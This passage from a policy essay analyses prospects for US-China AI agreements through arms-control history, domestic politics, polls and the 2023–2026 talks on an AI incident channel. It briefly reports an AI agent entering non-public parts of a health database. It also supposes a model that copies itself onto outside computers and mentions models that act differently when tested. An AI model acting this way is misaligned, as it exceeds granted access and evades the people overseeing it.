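The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although its ban was permanent. According to NTI, by 2013 the United States was raising concerns about Russian violations and Russia was making its own accusations. Without inspectors, each side relied on intelligence that it didn't want to reveal. The treaty ended in August 2019 when the United States withdrew. NATO blames Russia's development of banned missiles. Cameron (2019), in *The U.S. officially withdrew from the INF Treaty*, also points to China, which wasn't bound by the treaty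 and had built many missiles of the banned type. An AI agreement between two countries would face a similar strain if a third country caught up with them.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. In the first year, each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes how the inspections confirmed the data the two governments gave each other. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with complaints.

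Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of breaking the treaty (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. The U.S. State Department (2025) said it could no longer give details of Russia's total forces without Russian data. It still estimated from its own intelligence that Russia was probably near the warhead limit in 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year.

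New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits informally for a year, but the United States let the treaty lapse without a formal reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each government loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, though it considers that highly unlikely.

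Missile launch warnings lasted longer than limits on nuclear arms. After Russia suspended New START, the United States continued to notify it of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement (U.S. State Department, 2023), and Russia said it would do the same. A channel for AI incidents could similarly survive disputes that would end a treaty on AI development.

The most serious loss for AI may be the habit of keeping arms control separate from other disputes. Putin made Russia's return to New START conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. Keohane expected issue linkage to discourage cheating, but it can also end an agreement that nobody has broken.

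The repeated game described earlier shows when linkage does more harm than good. Tying restraint to trade worth 1 a round lowered the minimum weight *w* on the future from 0.5 to 0.4. Now suppose that in each round there is a chance *h* that some other quarrel will end both the trade and the restraint. Restraint then pays only if

*w*(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.4.

If *h* is 10%, the minimum *w* is about 0.44, so linkage still helps. The minimum returns to 0.5 when *h* is 20% and rises to about 0.57 when *h* is 30%. Two governments that expect frequent crises over Taiwan or tariffs would do better to keep an AI agreement separate, if domestic politics allows it.

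Inspectors are also hard to replace. The last Americans to inspect a Russian missile base under New START did so in early 2020, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that funding cuts have reduced the government's capacity to carry out a new agreement. The group considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory in the near future, and suggests that governments use satellites to count missile launchers and bombers instead. Satellites would be a much poorer substitute for AI inspections, because they can't detect what chips are computing.

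## Whether nationalism stops leaders from making agreements

Nationalist leaders do sign agreements with rivals. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, flew to Beijing in 1972, and Ronald Reagan agreed with Moscow to destroy a whole class of missiles. But nationalism can still get in the way, by three routes:

- Voters may punish a leader who concedes something to a rival.
- Voters and leaders may object to a deal because the rival gains from it too.
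- A government may distrust international bodies so much that it rejects any agreement they would run.

Voters seem to punish leaders who make concessions, though they are easier on those with a reputation for toughness. Fewer people mind another country gaining than one might expect. The United States has left many international bodies because it distrusts them, but that distrust hasn't stopped Trump from dealing directly with Xi Jinping.

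### Negotiating at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as playing at two tables, one with foreign negotiators and the other with domestic legislators, party figures, officials and interest groups. A move that makes sense at one table can be a disaster at the other, and a deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam calls all the agreements that the people at a country's domestic table would approve its "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

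Suppose an AI agreement turns on how many American data centres Chinese inspectors may visit, and China won't sign for fewer than three. What Washington can accept depends on who has to approve it:

| Who must approve in Washington | Most sites the US can accept | Fewest China can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 6 | 3 | 3 to 6 sites |
| A majority in Congress | 4 | 3 | 3 or 4 sites |
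| Two thirds of the Senate | 2 | 3 | None |

The middle row may suit an American negotiator best, because Congress would reject anything above four and the Chinese side knows it. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Nationalist voters and legislators can therefore help a leader get better terms, unless they demand so much that no deal is acceptable to both sides.

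They also create the danger of what Putnam called "involuntary defection", in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved at home. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this danger out. A rival may not be able to tell involuntary defection from deliberate cheating, and has equal reason to fear both.

Autocrats also have to negotiate with groups at home. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. China's armed forces and security services would presumably want a say in whether American inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre.

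Domestic divisions can also make a deal possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to spend more, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free its oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, let other countries push him into a stimulus he privately favoured, and American officials occasionally asked foreign negotiators to press them harder on oil imports. An American official who wants compulsory safety tests could likewise argue for them in Congress by pointing to a Chinese offer to accept the same tests. But the governments at Bonn were allies bargaining over economic policy, and an official who welcomed pressure from Beijing would have to be much more discreet.

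### When public promises bind

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called this loss an "audience cost" and argued it grows as a public confrontation continues. Bluffing therefore becomes riskier, so a leader's willingness to keep escalating is some evidence of how much the dispute matters. Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

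The idea applies to promises as well as threats. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a government that races while the other holds back gets 5 instead of 3. If breaking a public promise to hold back does the leader 3 points of political damage at home, racing is worth only 2, so holding back is better as long as the other side does too. If voters also forgive a leader for racing once the rival has cheated, the game becomes a stag hunt. The same political damage can discourage an agreement when a president has told voters that no Chinese inspector will ever enter an American data centre, because accepting inspections would break that promise.

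Both effects may be weak in practice. Political scientists who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any, partly because leaders avoid threats they can't back out of, and partly because voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Voters also can't punish a leader for a training run that is kept secret.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. The results give some evidence of audience costs, since people disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force beforehand. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, so Chinese officials can make such threats without losing much room to compromise. Approval also rose when official statements presented restraint now as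 a way to succeed later. Beijing could probably justify limits on AI with a similar argument, although the experiments did not cover AI agreements.

### Why hawks pay less for making peace

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. One of its experiments, run in April and May 2017, used a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China are very tense and the Arctic is a flashpoint. Some, chosen at random, learned that the president was a hawk, who favours confrontation, and others that he was a dove, who favours cooperation. The president then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic or left things as they were.

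Mattes and Weeks (2018) found that conciliation toward China raised disapproval of a dovish US president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12. When participants then learned that China had taken advantage of the United States, both kinds of president lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. When they learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost some.

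Participants were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. An example shows why a hawk's proposal is stronger evidence that a deal is good. Suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that a deal with China would be good for the country, and that the president knows whether it would. If they expect a hawk to propose 60% of good deals and 10% of bad ones, a hawk's proposal should raise that chance to about 86% (0.3/(0.3 + 0.05)). If they expect a dove to propose every good deal and 60% of bad ones, a dove's proposal should raise it only to about 63%.

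A hawk's advantage therefore depends on whether voters think the leader is reluctant to make deals. Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation as a hawk could help him with North Korea. Three other political scientists, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, doubted this. Trump is also famous for liking deals. If voters start out 50% confident that a deal is good, and they expect a president to propose 90% of good deals and 80% of bad ones, a proposal raises their confidence only to about 53%.

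The experiment probably exaggerates how much an AI agreement would hurt any president politically. Its hypothetical president gave something up and got no promise in return, whereas an agreement on mutual restraint would also bind China.

The Senate's record fits the idea of a hawk's advantage. In 1988 it approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. In 1999 it rejected the nuclear test ban, which Bill Clinton had signed, by 51 votes to 48. The treaties were different, but most Democrats wanted arms control whoever negotiated it, and Reagan could win Republican votes that Clinton couldn't.

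Nixon's reputation as a hawk presumably helped him go to China, but the saying leaves out that public opinion had already shifted. When he announced the trip in July 1971, much of the public was delighted, after two decades of hostility to the Chinese communists. The historian Jeffrey Crean (2017) traced how American officials first tried to change the assumptions behind the old policy, and how the informed public and then the mass public dropped their opposition to a new one. By the time Nixon went, the trip was to his political advantage. A hawk who tried the same thing in 1955 might have failed.

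Hostile opinion evidently doesn't prevent talks between the United States and China. Trump went to China in May 2026 and came back with an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails" (Wang, 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). He received Xi in Washington in September. *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, concluded that hostile voters and policymakers now rule out a second Nixon. Trump's meetings with Xi make that look too strong, although they don't compare with what Nixon did.

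In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argued that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies, because voters know less than their leaders and have to judge whom to believe. Autocrats don't need to persuade voters, and the insiders who can remove them usually know foreign affairs well enough to judge a deal for themselves. A dove's eagerness is therefore an advantage in an autocracy. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev fit this pattern of a democratic hawk negotiating with an autocratic dove, as do Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

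Two successes can't show that other pairings fail, and Nixon's partner in Beijing, Mao Zedong, was not a dove. Mao had another reason to deal because he feared the Soviet Union. Xi doesn't seem much like Gorbachev or Sadat either. If Goldfien is right, an AI agreement lacks the eager partner that helped in the 1970s and 1980s, and would depend more on a shared fear.

### How Beijing handles nationalist anger

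The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in an interview with The Diplomat, *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), that Chinese leaders can't simply switch nationalism on and off. The anger is partly genuine, and protesters who start by attacking a foreign country may go on to attack their own government for being weak. Because of this risk, Beijing signals its intentions when it decides whether to allow protests. Allowing them shows resolve, because it makes compromise harder for the government. If Beijing instead forbids them, it damages its patriotic credentials, which suggests that it wants a settlement.

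In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew. Students wanted to demonstrate, but the Chinese government forbade it and repeatedly told American diplomats that the incident should not become a major affair. The two sides agreed on wording that let the crew go home. Two years earlier, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government had let crowds throw stones at the American embassy.

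Weiss warned that social media was making nationalist anger harder to suppress, and that uneven censorship made China's intentions harder to judge. A foreign government trying to judge those intentions on AI should therefore look at what Beijing lets people say about American chip controls before a summit. It should also look outside the biggest cities, where the authorities keep the tightest control.

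AI causes little open argument in China, which Wang attributes to state control rather than public consent. Xi would therefore face less public resistance to a deal than an American president would. But if Chinese citizens can't press their government for AI safety, American negotiators have one less sign that might help them judge whether Beijing's interest in it will last.

### Whether people mind another country's gain

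Grieco thought states care about the gap between their own gains and a rival's. People sometimes cite an experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim as evidence that ordinary Americans feel the same way about trade, but its result is more complicated.

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017), 2,350 Americans each read about a trade policy under consideration. The policy would either create jobs in the United States and destroy them in the partner country, do the reverse, or create jobs in both. Participants rated their support on a four-point scale.

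Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Support was 69% higher on average when the United States gained jobs, and only 22% were in favour when one American lost a job so that 1,000 foreigners could gain one. But they didn't mind if the partner gained too. When Americans gained jobs, average support was 2.78 if the partner lost jobs and 2.74 if it gained them, a difference that could easily be chance. The average American's *k* in Grieco's formula was therefore about zero.

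That average combines two groups with opposite preferences. People who scored high on social dominance orientation, a liking for hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while people who scored low preferred the policy that helped both countries. Half the sample saw trade as a contest that one side must lose, and they also preferred the partner to lose. Only 11% believed that trade creates jobs on both sides.

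The experiment didn't name the partner country, so *k* may well be higher when people think about China. AI also looks more like a contest than trade does, especially to people who hear it described as a race. A politician who wants support for an agreement might do best to talk about what Americans get from it. But participants also thought their own country gained less when the partner gained, even though the policy had the same effect on American jobs in both versions. An agreement may therefore look like a worse deal to Americans simply because it visibly pleases Beijing.

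### The forecast of AI nationalism

The British investor Ian Hogarth predicted in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. He expected an arms race between the leading countries, and he expected governments to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He hoped that countries would later treat AI as a global public good.

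Much of this has happened. Abiri recounts that in October 2018 Xi told Chinese leaders to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. By 2025, politicians in both American parties were describing AI as a race. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win. The US government restricted chip sales and, in 2025, bought about a tenth of Intel. Nvidia gave up trying to buy the British chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators from several governments objected, including Britain's, which raised national security concerns.

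Hogarth's forecast is less helpful on whether nationalism prevents agreements. American companies build products on Chinese models, and Washington wants other countries to buy its AI, which doesn't look like countries closing themselves off. Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce that turned into the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute soon tested models with its American counterpart. A government can pursue national advantage in AI and still cooperate on safety, at least with an ally.

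Describing AI development as a race may make cooperation with a rival harder. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications on the phrase "AI Cold War" and traces it to a magazine article of October 2018. Critics in those publications argued that the idea exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology firms and defence contractors avoid regulation, and discourages joint research. They compared it with the Cold War "missile gap", American officials' mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the incentive to use such language: in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". From the Chinese side, Xiao worries in *Beyond the AI Race* that the framing is changing how policymakers, companies and the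 public in both countries see the whole relationship.

This shows that officials and lobbyists find race language useful, but not that it changes voters' minds. An early survey experiment suggests that it may not change them much. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy group, showed Americans different messages about competition with China and then asked about military AI and cooperation. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that a nationalist message and an appeal to common humanity both had little effect. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27% lower among people shown a warning about the dangers of an arms race. The survey took place before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may be firmer now.

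### What people want from AI rules

Most Americans want AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said it was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Leading the world in AI matters to fewer Americans than politicians' speeches might suggest. In a late June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to do so, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. This result is hard to compare with RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, whose title suggests stronger feelings, because RAND asked people to rate importance from 0 to 10.

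Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reported a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists who campaign on AI and have an obvious interest in the outcome.

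So American voters probably wouldn't punish a president merely for limiting AI, but they might if the president seemed to be trusting China. In an older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. This distrust is more a reason to verify agreements than to avoid them, since a president who can point to inspectors doesn't have to ask voters to trust China.

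Fear of AI doesn't always make people want restraint, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to be warier of it. Perhaps they think that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it. Some of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll may feel the same way.

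Chinese people may favour AI rules without favouring international ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged invented AI policies that varied at random in their aims, how they worked, and whether they were national or international. People with internationalist attitudes favoured international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, while Americans showed no clear preference, so the Trump administration's hostility to global bodies doesn't seem to reflect strong public demand about AI. That hostility wouldn't rule out a verified deal with China, since American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile sites without a global body. But it does make it harder to bring in the other countries that such a deal would eventually need.

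### Trump's changing statements

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month he agreed with Xi to hold further talks on AI. On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

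Electoral pressure is one explanation. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI before the November midterms, and the president had a reason to soften his tone because 73% of the public shares a worry he calls a hoax. But he had agreed to the talks with Xi weeks before the vote, and he restated his opposition to regulation after it, so electoral pressure can only be part of the explanation. He may also see no contradiction between talking to Beijing about accidents and not regulating American companies.

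Trump's position shifted, which is evidence against the idea that nationalism fixes what a leader will accept. A purely American rule might not meet the condition he attached in November, because Chinese companies could carry on, but a limit that bound both countries would be much more likely to. By that logic, a nationalist should prefer an agreement with China to regulation at home, though Trump hasn't said so publicly.

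Beijing has its own reason for caution, because a president who can move from "hoax" to guardrails in two months can move back. Audience costs won't stop him if his supporters accept both positions. Chinese negotiators might therefore ask for a treaty, which is harder to abandon than a president's word. It would need the votes of 67 senators, including many Republicans. If a Republican president wanted a treaty, he would be better placed than any Democrat to win their support.

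## The US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also want humans to stay in charge of major military decisions. The two governments have published almost nothing about how this will work. The talks are still the best current test of the four views, because the two rivals arranged them while the United States was tightening its chip controls and leaving international bodies.

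### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to *Xi, Biden conclude 'strategic, historic and directional' summit* (2023), they reached over 20 points of agreement in all, including one to resume high-level military contact.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The American officials came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

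In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It required little change from either, since neither was known to be planning to automate that decision, and neither can check what the other's command system does.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject of AI in Beijing in May 2026, when relations were poor. Washington had just sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces, and Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China,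 U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Observers read the summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. In the view of Shanghai's Fudan University (2026), the meeting had given AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the competition had not changed and that later meetings would be used to manage tensions and test commitments.

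The next AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

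Trump received Xi in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards.

| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
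| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The texts match closely enough to show that the two sides agreed on a dialogue and a channel. The White House also said both presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference could matter because "super intelligence", in its usual sense, might not cover any model in use today. Trump seems to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably have the same systems in mind, but they would be wise to confirm this in writing.

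Their wider aims are further apart. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). But the US chip controls are meant to guard against China. Kratsios said the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

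The fullest public agenda for the next round came from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The post suggested that they first agree on how to grade AI risks, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also called for giving more countries a voice, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

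American specialists had more modest hopes. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, and on models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

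### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If Chinese and American officials tell each other how they test models for hacking ability, each side may find dangers it would have missed. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

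Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on renting chips abroad. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

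Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military decisions, and it presented the remark as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly, since Beijing accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. But both governments published that commitment. Beijing could deny having made the Shenzhen commitment if an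 American official accused China of breaking it.

Bessent's wording could also allow a general to approve an attack and then let AI choose hundreds of targets, since a human would still have been involved in launching the operation. Countries would be more tempted to cheat than on an agreement about nuclear launch. No general needs a computer to decide on nuclear war, but a drone that waits for a human may lose to one that doesn't. Outsiders also can't tell from the wreckage whether a human gave the order.

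### Whether the November exchange took place

EconoTimes reported that neither government had given a date for the exchange by 17 November. A week later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. No separate meeting or list of delegates had become public by then, so it is uncertain whether officials met in the last days of November. In an article accompanying Caixin's description, Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

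The White House could perhaps count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange its text promised "by November", since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But an hour that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran would be a poor substitute for a day of talks between specialists.

### How far the results go

The table places each result on the five levels of cooperation, from exchanging information to verified restraint.

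| Result | Level | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Exchanging information | Both governments |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Mutual restraint, without verification | Both governments |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchanging information | Both governments |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warning of incidents | Both governments |
| Exchange of testing practices, expected from November 2026 | The easiest part of sharing safety tests | US officials |
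| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Too vague to place; perhaps common standards | Trump |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Mutual restraint, without verification | Bessent |

Everything both governments announced in 2026 belongs to the two easiest levels. The two promises of restraint concern how armies use AI, and neither would slow the development of more capable models.

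Even the incident channel is mostly a plan. The public statements leave out:

- The threshold for an alert. The Americans proposed incidents that threaten national security, while the Chinese post wrote of models that escape or get out of control. A model that copied itself onto a Chinese university's computers and did nothing else would clearly meet the second description but perhaps not the first.
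- The staff. An alert at three in the morning needs somebody to receive it who understands the technology and can reach a minister. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so having a line doesn't guarantee an answer.
- Duties after an alert. The sender might have to shut the model down, hand over technical details or help clean up the damage, or it might have no duty at all.
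- Verification. Neither side has explained how it would check that a warning was true or that the other had reported everything it should.
- Limits on development. Neither government has announced any.

The missing threshold could do harm. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is a 40% chance that Washington sent it as an attack. They expect Washington to warn them after 80% of accidents, and to send the same warning after 20% of attacks to disguise them as accidents. A warning would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 14% (0.08/0.56). Without one, their estimate would rise to about 73% (0.32/0.44), because they would have expected a warning after an accident.

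But if the Americans have privately set a higher bar and report only 30% of accidents, silence is much weaker evidence of an attack. Chinese officials who knew about the higher bar would put the chance of an attack at about 43%, while those who didn't would still put it at 73%. For the officials who didn't know, the channel would make a dangerous misunderstanding more likely than having no channel at all. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warning that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

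During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian health database. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The incident would be a good practice case for the American and Chinese governments. If the database had been Chinese, some American officials would probably have considered the incident too minor to report, and Chinese officials might have disagreed.

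### Trade, politics and friendship

Trade, as well as fear of AI, may explain the talks. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but in 2026 the people negotiating tariffs took over. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent were trying to preserve a trade truce, and a channel without rules was an easy way for them to show progress. George Chen, a consultant, said in Shenzhen that both sides may want to show results by starting with something "relatively easy," by which he meant farm trade rather than AI (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But promising to send warnings is about as easy if neither side has to define what calls for one.

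Both presidents also favour non-binding agreements. On the day of their Shenzhen meeting, they joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As summarised in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), the declaration also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials, but not AI.

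Personal diplomacy may explain the AI channel. The midterm elections can't, because Trump had already agreed to the channel in September. He told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. If he is right, the countries may have problems under their successors. The September summit produced some arrangements that could outlast the two men, including a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw this as an effort to make stability less dependent on the leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

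Putting AI under the trade talks has clearly helped by bringing in senior officials whom their presidents trust, but it also exposes the AI talks to every quarrel about tariffs. In September the presidents extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. In the earlier example of linked agreements, linkage stopped helping once the chance that some other dispute would end them all reached 20% a round. A truce that needs renewing every few months could easily carry a risk that high.

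### How the four views fare

The incident channel is only weak evidence that rivals cooperate against a shared danger. People who hold that view would have predicted that two hostile governments could agree on warnings and that new chip controls wouldn't stop them from meeting, but a government worried about tariffs would have done much the same. If both sides had been alarmed about AI, they should have hurried to define an incident, yet two months after the September summit they had published no definition.

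The talks produced little, as the view that cooperation needs a working international order would predict, but that view was less successful at predicting that they would produce anything. If the two governments had already had a standing body for AI, its secretariat could have drafted the alert form. Chatham House's phrase "near impossible" was too strong for an agreement to exchange warnings, though it may still be right about an agreement on limits. Supporters of the view can add that the summits, the truce and the new Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, amount to a small bilateral order, and that the AI talks depended on it.

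China kept talking while the controls tightened, as advocates of national strength would have expected. But they also expect pressure to produce concessions, and China has made no publicly announced concessions on AI. The talks also advanced while the American lead in models was shrinking, which is awkward for their argument. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October, China Daily reported. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). The claim flatters Beijing and is hard to verify, but it fits the estimates at least as well as the American account does.

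People who look to the UN and the middle powers for cooperation on AI would have expected the United States and China to agree on little, and would not be surprised that Australia has no place in a channel between the two. However, the only new AI warning system between the two countries came from their presidents and trade negotiators, not from the UN.

These predictions differ little at the easy levels, so the evidence so far doesn't show which view is right. There may be more evidence in the next few weeks. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result on AI will probably come from the two presidents' meeting. A published definition of an incident, or even a test message through the channel, would be more useful than another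 statement about guardrails.

The trade truce could also provide a clearer test than any summit of why the two governments discuss AI. If it lapses in January and officials keep discussing AI incidents, they are probably motivated partly by fear of AI. If the AI talks stop when the tariff talks do, they were probably a by-product of trade negotiations.
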